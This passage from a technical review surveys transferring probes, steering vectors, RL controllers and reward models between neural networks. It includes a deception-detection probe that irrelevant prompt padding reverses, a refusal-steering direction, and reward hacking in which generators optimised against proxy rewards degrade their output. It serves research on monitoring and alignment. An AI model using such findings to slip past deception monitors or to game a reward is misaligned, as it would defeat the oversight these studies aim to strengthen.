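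In all three models, the best probe for truthfulness steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. Gemma's mean difference was almost useless as a probe for truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.60, but it still steered the model. Someone who wants to both detect and change a property should therefore use a separate direction for each.

### Maps fitted on output vectors

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fit a map between two models without running either on any text. Models with the same tokenizer have output vectors for the same tokens, so they use 100,000 of these tokens to fit a least-squares map from model A's output vectors to model B's, then apply it to A's steering vectors. They tested this within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, with vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and hallucination, and report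 that steering vectors can be transferred this way.

That is slightly surprising, because output vectors work like probes that compute each token's score from the final activations. If the final activations satisfy h_A = M h_B and the two models give the same scores, the probe rule converts A's output vectors into B's, so the fitted map is roughly Mᵀ. Converting a steering vector requires M⁻¹. In the example with two features, this method would turn the steering vector (1, 1) into (2, 0.5) instead of the correct (0.5, 2).

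It probably works anyway for two reasons. First, Lee and colleagues found that the cosines between output vectors are similar in most models of the same family, as they would be if the spaces differed mainly by a rotation. Second, a vector mapped with the wrong rule can still point in roughly the right direction. Between Llama and Qwen, for example, Sadeghi and Becker got 61% of the native steering effect for truthfulness with the probe rule and 64% with the steering rule.

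### What text the map needs

The maps fitted on Wikipedia text explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new Wikipedia text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker note that some of the steering loss may therefore come from the map rather than from a real difference between the models.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* by changing the text used to fit the map. They studied all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. They transferred a sentiment probe and a correctness direction, which scores the candidate answers to a question so that the model can pick the highest-scoring one. They computed the correctness direction from 50 labelled questions by averaging the difference between the activations for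 the right answer and those for the wrong ones.

They measured recovery,

(carried − baseline) / (native − baseline),

where the baseline is the accuracy of the receiving model without any such direction, and the native figure is its accuracy with its own. If a model gets 50% of questions right unaided, 80% with its own direction and 74% with a carried one, recovery is 80%. The table gives recovery on two sets of questions, and the accuracy of the carried sentiment probe. The receiving models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%.

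| Fitting text or control | ARC science questions, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled task text | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar text from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Random direction in A, carried to B | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
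| Random direction in B | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

Adding unlabelled text from the tool's own domain made a large difference, especially on ARC. Comparisons with random directions show that the gains were specific to the transferred tool. Recovery for the random directions is far below zero on ARC because scoring answers with them is about as accurate as guessing, and much less accurate than the unaided models.

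The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, so covering the subject was not enough. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer, but the ordinary text contained only questions. The map needs to be fitted on examples of the kind of activations that the tool is applied to.

Armstrong and colleagues also transferred a direction that affects whether a model refuses requests. It kept about half of its steering effect with the general map, and essentially all of it when the text used to fit the map included relevant prompts. Random directions had almost no effect. This result supports the suspicion that Sadeghi and Becker's steering losses came partly from their maps, but it comes from the study's only steering test.

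Random controls are especially important for steering, because pushing a model's activations in almost any direction can change its behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Syed that transferred a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The transferred direction changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

### A score for how well the text covers the tool

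Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a coverage score, c, which needs no labels from the receiving model. Ridge regression shrinks directions along which the fitting text varies little, and coverage is the fraction of the tool direction's length that remains after this shrinkage. In the earlier ridge example, with variances of 99 and 1, coverage is 0.92 for a tool that reads the first feature and 0.10 for one that reads the second.

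Suppose that the relationship between the two models is exactly linear apart from random noise, on both the fitting text and the tool's text. Then the angle θ between the expected carried direction and B's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the two models. With κ = 1, coverage of 0.95 limits the angle to about 18 degrees, while 0.58, the average for ARC with ordinary questions, allows 55 degrees. κ is large when B represents the tool's direction weakly compared with others, and then the limit can be useless even with good coverage.

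Across all runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was about 0.7 for the two sets of questions and 0.45 for sentiment. When the fitting text was the same, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would do well, at least for refusal. Coverage is therefore a check on the fitting text and gives little information about whether two particular models are compatible.

Maps can fail badly outside the text they were fitted on. In the same study, a map fitted on one subject had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that subject and −1.94 on eight others. A negative R² means the map did worse than always predicting the average vector. Fitting on all nine subjects gave 0.47, but a map fitted on eight of them still scored −0.62 on the ninth. Most failures disappear when the fitting text includes the relevant subject, but someone transferring a specification meant for unforeseen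 situations can't know the subject in advance.

The number of labels saved may also be modest. For ARC, the carried direction did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions on the receiving model, and worse than one built from 200. With only ten reviews, however, the carried sentiment probe was 9 points more accurate than a probe built from labels. For refusal, a new direction needs no supervision beyond choosing the relevant prompts by category, so carrying the old one saved no labelling. Carrying a specification is most useful when suitable text is easy to find but labels for it are hard to get.

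### From a base model to its successors

When a developer trains a base model further, the new model inherits the base model's coordinates, so a probe trained on the base model may work on the new one without a learned map. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with a probe for harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 series. Each had two successors, a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples prepared with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

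Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Each test used kinds of prompt that were absent from the probe's training data. The probes' AUROC on the base models was 0.88 to 0.93. When Tsatsos applied the probes unchanged to the successors, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench.

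The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In the four cases where it turned most, the probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010, so the angle poorly predicted whether the probe still worked. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts in the distilled models.

If the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, a turn of θ would reduce the separation between them to cos θ of its original size, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because some of the turn was perpendicular to the probe's direction, where it doesn't affect the score.

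Sadeghi and Becker's results also show that the angle between two vectors can be a poor guide to whether they have similar effects. Two of the sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had about 70% of its steering effect. Testing a transferred probe or steering vector is therefore better than measuring how closely it points in the expected direction.

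Stable AUROC doesn't guarantee stable classifications either. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, but a detector with a fixed threshold will then flag more prompts. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in OR-Bench when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled models. Thresholds also didn't transfer between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

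Reusing a probe without a learned map between models depends on both models having been trained from the same base model. Tsatsos mentions an earlier Anthropic experiment in which directions for detecting hidden bad behaviour worked across models that shared a base, but not across models with different bases.

### A deception probe across families

A deception detector would be among the most valuable probes to transfer, since people can't reliably label lies they don't notice. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) transferred one between three small models from different families, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. The method uses relative representations instead of an affine map, with 48 neutral prompts as anchors. It standardises the similarities to these anchors within each model and trains a linear probe on them.

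The examples were honest answers and instructed lies about 24 facts. The average AUROC across families was 0.933 when the lies in training and testing came from the same role-play instruction. Nyoma then trained the probe on role-play lies and tested it on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average was 0.821 when both the family and the instruction changed, so the probe must detect something more general than the wording of one instruction.

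The probe could still be detecting prompt length, because the instructions to lie made those prompts longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to match. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but it failed for pairs that included Phi-3. From Qwen to Phi-3, AUROC fell from 0.96 to almost 0, which is worse than chance because the probe ranked nearly every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies.

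Prompt length may not be the explanation, since the filler also had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations. Nyoma leaves the question open, but in either case something irrelevant to honesty reversed the detector.

Nyoma also tried to steer Qwen with the mean difference between lies and honest answers. Adding it never produced a coherent false answer to any of eight questions, and subtracting it from a lie never restored the truth. Adding it had succeeded all eight times on a looser test, which counted any answer without the correct word as a success, but the outputs were mostly nonsense. These experiments are small, and the model was told or invited to tell every lie, so they are weak evidence about a model that deceives for reasons of its own.

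### The same concept or a correlate

A deception probe transferred from model A to model B might detect deception in B, or it might detect something that usually accompanies deception, such as long prompts or role-play. The probe may already detect this correlate in A, in which case even a perfect map will preserve the error. Or the probe may detect deception in A, but the map may turn it into a probe for the correlate in B.

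As an example of the second case, suppose A represents whether an answer is a lie, B represents only whether the prompt is long, and these two features agree on 95% of the text used to fit the map. The best map predicts whether the answer is a lie from whether the prompt is long, so the transferred probe is right on 95% of similar text and wrong on the other 5%. Like other rare errors that a good average fit can hide, these would hardly affect the usual scores.

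Comparing a probe with random directions can't show whether it detects deception or only a correlate such as prompt length. If the lies in a dataset have longer prompts, a probe for length would also beat a random direction. Distinguishing the two requires data in which the concept and the correlate don't occur together, such as long honest prompts and short deceptive ones. XSTest provides such data for alarming words, and Nyoma's padding does so for length. Changing the instruction that produces the lies is a weaker test, because the old and new instructions may share other features.

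Running A's original probe on the same examples helps locate the error. If both probes fire on long honest prompts, the original was already responding to length. If only the transferred probe does, the problem is in the map or B's representation, and comparing the transferred probe with one trained on B can help tell which.

Another useful test is to compare a probe with a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words of the prompt but none of the activations. Tsatsos recommends one for every probe. On XSTest, the best baseline had an AUROC of 0.73, well below the probes' 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench, the best baseline had 0.64 and the base models' probes had 0.67 to 0.84, so one model's probe barely beat it. When a probe and a baseline do equally well, the probe may still be detecting the concept, but that dataset provides no evidence that it is.

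If steering along a transferred probe's direction doesn't change model B's behaviour, the probe may still read the intended feature rather than a correlate, because good probes often steer badly even in the model they come from.

If the map is the problem, fitting it on better text may solve it. One can add unlabelled examples in which the concept and the correlate disagree, so that the regression error increases if the map conflates the two. This is a more specific version of adding text from the tool's domain, and it works only if B represents the concept.

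## Stitched agents in reinforcement learning

An agent uses its network's activations to act, whereas a probe only reads them. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so a map between two agents has to work for hundreds of steps in a row. Simple maps do this well in a driving game that tolerates small errors, but poorly in games that need more precision. These experiments transfer behavior between agents, and there is much less evidence about transferring a reward.

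### Encoders, controllers and errors that compound

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The total it collects in one attempt, or episode, is its return. If the agent plays from pictures, we can split its network into an encoder φ, which turns a picture o into features, and a controller ψ, which turns the features into an action. With an encoder from network B and a controller from network A, the stitched agent's action is

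ψ_A(T(φ_B(o))).

This is an ordinary stitched model whose output is an action instead of a class.

When a classifier gets one picture wrong, the next picture is unaffected. When an agent steers slightly wrong, it ends up somewhere slightly different and has to choose its next action from there. Let e_t be its distance from where it should be after t steps. Suppose that each step multiplies this distance by λ, and that the map's error adds ε:

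e_{t+1} = λe_t + ε.

If λ is 0.9, the agent keeps correcting its course and the distance never exceeds 10ε. If λ is 1.1, the distance reaches about 1,160ε after 50 steps. Some mistakes can't be corrected. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal mistake at each step will fail in about 63% of episodes that last 1,000 steps.

Errors can also take the agent to places where T is unreliable. Researchers usually fit T on images from a trained agent's normal play, but a stitched agent that has gone off course may see quite different ones.

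### Joining drivers trained under different conditions

Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, stitched agents using relative representations, so their controllers read each picture's similarities to a set of anchors. The controller has to learn from these similarities while the encoder is still learning. Every update to the encoder moves the anchors' vectors, which changes the controller's input even for a picture it has seen before. To slow this down, R3L uses a moving average of each anchor's vectors:

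new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current vector.

A past vector's weight then takes about 700 updates to fall by half. (The equation in the paper puts the 0.999 on the current vector, which would hardly slow the anchors at all, so the two weights are probably the wrong way round there.)

The main test was CarRacing, a game in which the agent sees a car from above and earns reward for progress along a track. Ricciardi and colleagues varied the grass colour and camera distance, and also the task. In one version of the task the car loses 100 points for exceeding a speed of 35, in another the commands are in a different order, and in a third the car can't idle.

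The two encoders need matching pictures for the anchors. Ricciardi and colleagues got these by recolouring pictures or replaying the same actions on the same track under both conditions. Whoever makes the pairs therefore decides which situations the method treats as equivalent.

*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called SAPS, which avoids the special training that relative representations require. SAPS runs the encoders of two ordinary trained agents on matching pictures and fits an affine map between their features in closed form.

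The table shows average scores in CarRacing. The "intact" columns give the score of the agent that supplied the controller, after ordinary training and after R3L training.

| Encoder → controller | Intact, ordinary | Intact, R3L | Joined with no map | Stitched, R3L | Stitched, SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass → green grass, other seed | 829 | 832 | 175 | 781 | 822 |
| Red grass → blue grass | 852 | 811 | 22 | 803 | 809 |
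| Distant camera → green grass | 829 | 832 | 152 | 527 | 714 |
| Green grass → reordered commands | 879 | 874 | 106 | 781 | 846 |
| Green grass → speed limit | 996 | 624 | 148 | 268 | 764 |
| Red grass → speed limit | 996 | 624 | 83 | 476 | 824 |

Agents that differed only in their random seeds failed when joined directly, but either method restored most of the score. Training on more colours was not a substitute for stitching, since an agent trained on green, red and yellow grass failed on blue. Stitching also saves training time, because four agents, which take 13 hours to train in total, provide the parts for all 16 combinations of appearance and task. Training an agent for each combination would take 52 hours.

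The distant camera was harder, probably because it changes both how much of the track is visible and how the track looks. R3L did worst with the speed limit, but its unstitched agent scored only 624 there, so much of the loss did not come from stitching.

### Games that punish small errors

R3L did much worse in three Atari games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, intact R3L agents scored 20 or 21, while stitched agents averaged between −7 and 8. In Boxing, where 100 is a perfect score, stitching lowered the averages from 88–95 to 11–66. In Breakout, training with R3L often cut the score by half or more even before stitching, and most stitched agents scored much lower still. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that these games need high precision, so a small error in the features can lead to a wrong move that loses the game, whereas a driving agent can correct a mistake with its next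 few actions.

The average score can be misleading here. One set of stitched Pong agents had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20, close to the maximum of 21 possible with that mean. Nearly all of the games must therefore have ended in a heavy win or defeat. Some of the agents probably played almost perfectly while others could hardly play at all.

SAPS had similar trouble in LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft on a platform. Intact agents scored 221 against a white background and 192 against a red one. Stitched agents averaged between 8 and 52, far better than the −390 to −444 of agents joined without a map, but far below the intact agents. When the controller came from an agent trained in weaker gravity, SAPS scored −204 and −242, only slightly better than the −271 and −276 without a map. R3L has no scores for comparison because its agents could not be trained on this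 game.

Ricciardi and colleagues think LunarLander is very sensitive to small mismatches between the features, because a slight misalignment can send the spacecraft off course and make it crash. They also attribute the low averages mainly to some models that did very badly. The standard deviations of 44 to 61 don't fit this explanation well, because they suggest that few stitched agents came near 200.

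The usual similarity score, mean cosine, did not predict the failure in the landing game. Across both games, alignment raised the mean cosine between features of matching images from 0.23–0.30 to 0.92–0.99. For unit vectors, a cosine in the higher range still leaves an error of 0.14 to 0.40, which seems to be harmless in the driving game but disastrous in the landing game.

### What a high return leaves open

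A high return is good evidence that the map usually preserves what the controller needs. A car can't complete a lap unless its controller gets roughly the right information about the road at nearly every step, so driving is a stricter test than classifying separate pictures.

A map can lose a rare distinction with little effect on the average return, just as it can with little effect on average accuracy. If one episode in 100 contains a hazard, and ignoring it lowers the score by 500 points, a map that loses the hazard lowers the average return by 5 points. Each average for R3L in CarRacing comes from 160 scores, and for the green encoder with the red controller their standard deviation was 62. A 5-point loss would be undetectable there, because the standard error is about 5 points even if the scores are independent, and probably larger since they come from only four encoders and four controllers.

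The speed limit is a common distinction, but even there the return is ambiguous. With the green encoder, SAPS scored 764, 232 points below the intact agent. If the penalty for each instance of speeding is 100 points, the car may have broken the limit two or three times per episode. It may instead have obeyed the limit throughout and covered only three-quarters of the track. Neither paper reports how often the car exceeded 35, which would settle the question.

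A low return is ambiguous too. The map in LunarLander might preserve the difference between a landing and a crash but represent the spacecraft's height so imprecisely that the controller crashes. A crash detector would then transfer even though the controller doesn't.

A controller also contains only the actions that earned reward in training, while the reward function, which specifies the goal, is part of the game. A controller that learned to keep one car below a speed limit of 35 might exceed it in a car with a stronger engine, but a reward function that checks the speed would still apply. Stitched agents therefore provide only indirect evidence about transferring a goal, and more direct evidence requires transferring the reward function.

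### A reward model stitched into an image generator

The closest experiment is in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026), which concerns image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A reward model can score the finished picture, for instance on how much people would like it, but guiding the generator requires a score for the noisy, half-finished version. A value function predicts the final reward from an intermediate state like this.

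The method, StitchVM, builds a value function by feeding the output of the diffusion model's early layers (B) into the later layers of the reward model (A). The first step is direct matching, except that B gets a noisy version of the picture and A gets the clean one. The researchers fitted a linear map for each candidate pair of layers and chose the pair with the smallest error. They then added a small nonlinear part to the map and trained it together with the reward model's remaining layers. The training targets were the original reward model's outputs on clean pictures, so no human labels were needed. Because the reward model's layers also change, the stitched model's reward predictions don't depend on the map alone.

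One set of tests, on reward models made of a vision encoder and a language model, comes closer to a carried specification. The researchers retrained only layers on the vision side and kept the original language model and final reward calculation, which together score the image. However, the map in front of them was a deep network, which is much more flexible than an affine T.

One of these reward models, HPSv3, predicted people's preferences with 85.5% accuracy on clean pictures. The stitched version reached 84.5% at a noise level of 0.5, where 1 is pure noise, and 75.7% at 0.9. Some of this drop is unavoidable because heavy noise hides details that affect the reward.

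The position of the stitch mattered a lot. In a test with CLIP, moving the stitch past the early blocks raised the matching error about tenfold. Accuracy at finding the right caption or picture fell from about 49% to below 5%, even after further training. This is discouraging for transferring a specification defined on late features. Among the early blocks, the matching error hardly predicted which stitch would work best, so it was mainly useful for ruling out very bad stitches.

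### Optimising against the carried score

The researchers also trained generators to get high StitchVM scores, then judged the finished pictures with the original reward models and with others not used in training. With the training method DiffusionNFT, the StitchVM score gave almost the same results as the original reward on every measure and took less than half the computing time. With another method, DRaFT, it gave better results, probably because it can guide the early steps of generation as well as the last few. The researchers found no harm from replacing the original reward with the StitchVM score at this amount of optimisation.

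A second experiment used the scores to steer a generator without retraining it. Steering Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium towards a higher CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, had the following effects on its pictures.

| Steering | CLIP (target) | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.86 | 0.95 | 5.31 | 22.56 |
| Original CLIP score | 33.01 | 0.50 | 4.80 | 21.54 |
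| Score carried by StitchVM | 33.12 | 0.68 | 4.82 | 21.63 |

The target score rose and the other three fell, as expected when a proxy diverges from what people want. Steering with the original CLIP score did slightly more damage than steering with the carried one, so the problem was the specification, not the map. When the target was HPSv2, a model of human preferences, steering with the carried score raised every measure.

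These tests don't show what happens under strong optimisation. For steering, the researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the best average across all the scores, which excludes the strengths that badly degraded the pictures.

Strong optimisation has caused serious problems for reward models trained directly on a generator's internal features, with no map involved. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator trained against a fixed reward model of this kind raised its reward from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, but a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28 and image quality from 67.9 to 64.2. That run included a term to keep the generator close to real videos. Without it, the videos began to blur at about step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern for images. A held-out score first rose with the reward, then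 stalled or fell as the generator began to add unrequested people and drift towards an anime style. A carried reward would have these weaknesses as well as any errors from the map.

There appears to be no published experiment that carries a language model's reward head to another language model through a learned map, or that optimises hard against a reward carried this way. Two studies come near it by using models that already share much of their structure:

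- *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) takes the difference between an image generator and a version of it trained for higher reward, and uses this difference to guide another generator in the same latent space. In one test this recovered 70% of the original gain on a preference score.
- *SteerRM* (2026) finds sparse features for text formatting in one language reward model, and uses them to reduce formatting bias in five others from the same Llama family. Accuracy improved on the hardest comparisons but fell further on easy ones than when the features came from the same model, because the reward models give the shared features different weights.

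The second result suggests that features can carry over even when their contribution to the reward does not. A direct test would optimise B against the carried reward for a long time and score the same outputs with A's original reward. If the carried reward kept rising while the original fell, the map would be the problem. If both rose while people liked the results less, the problem would be the original reward.
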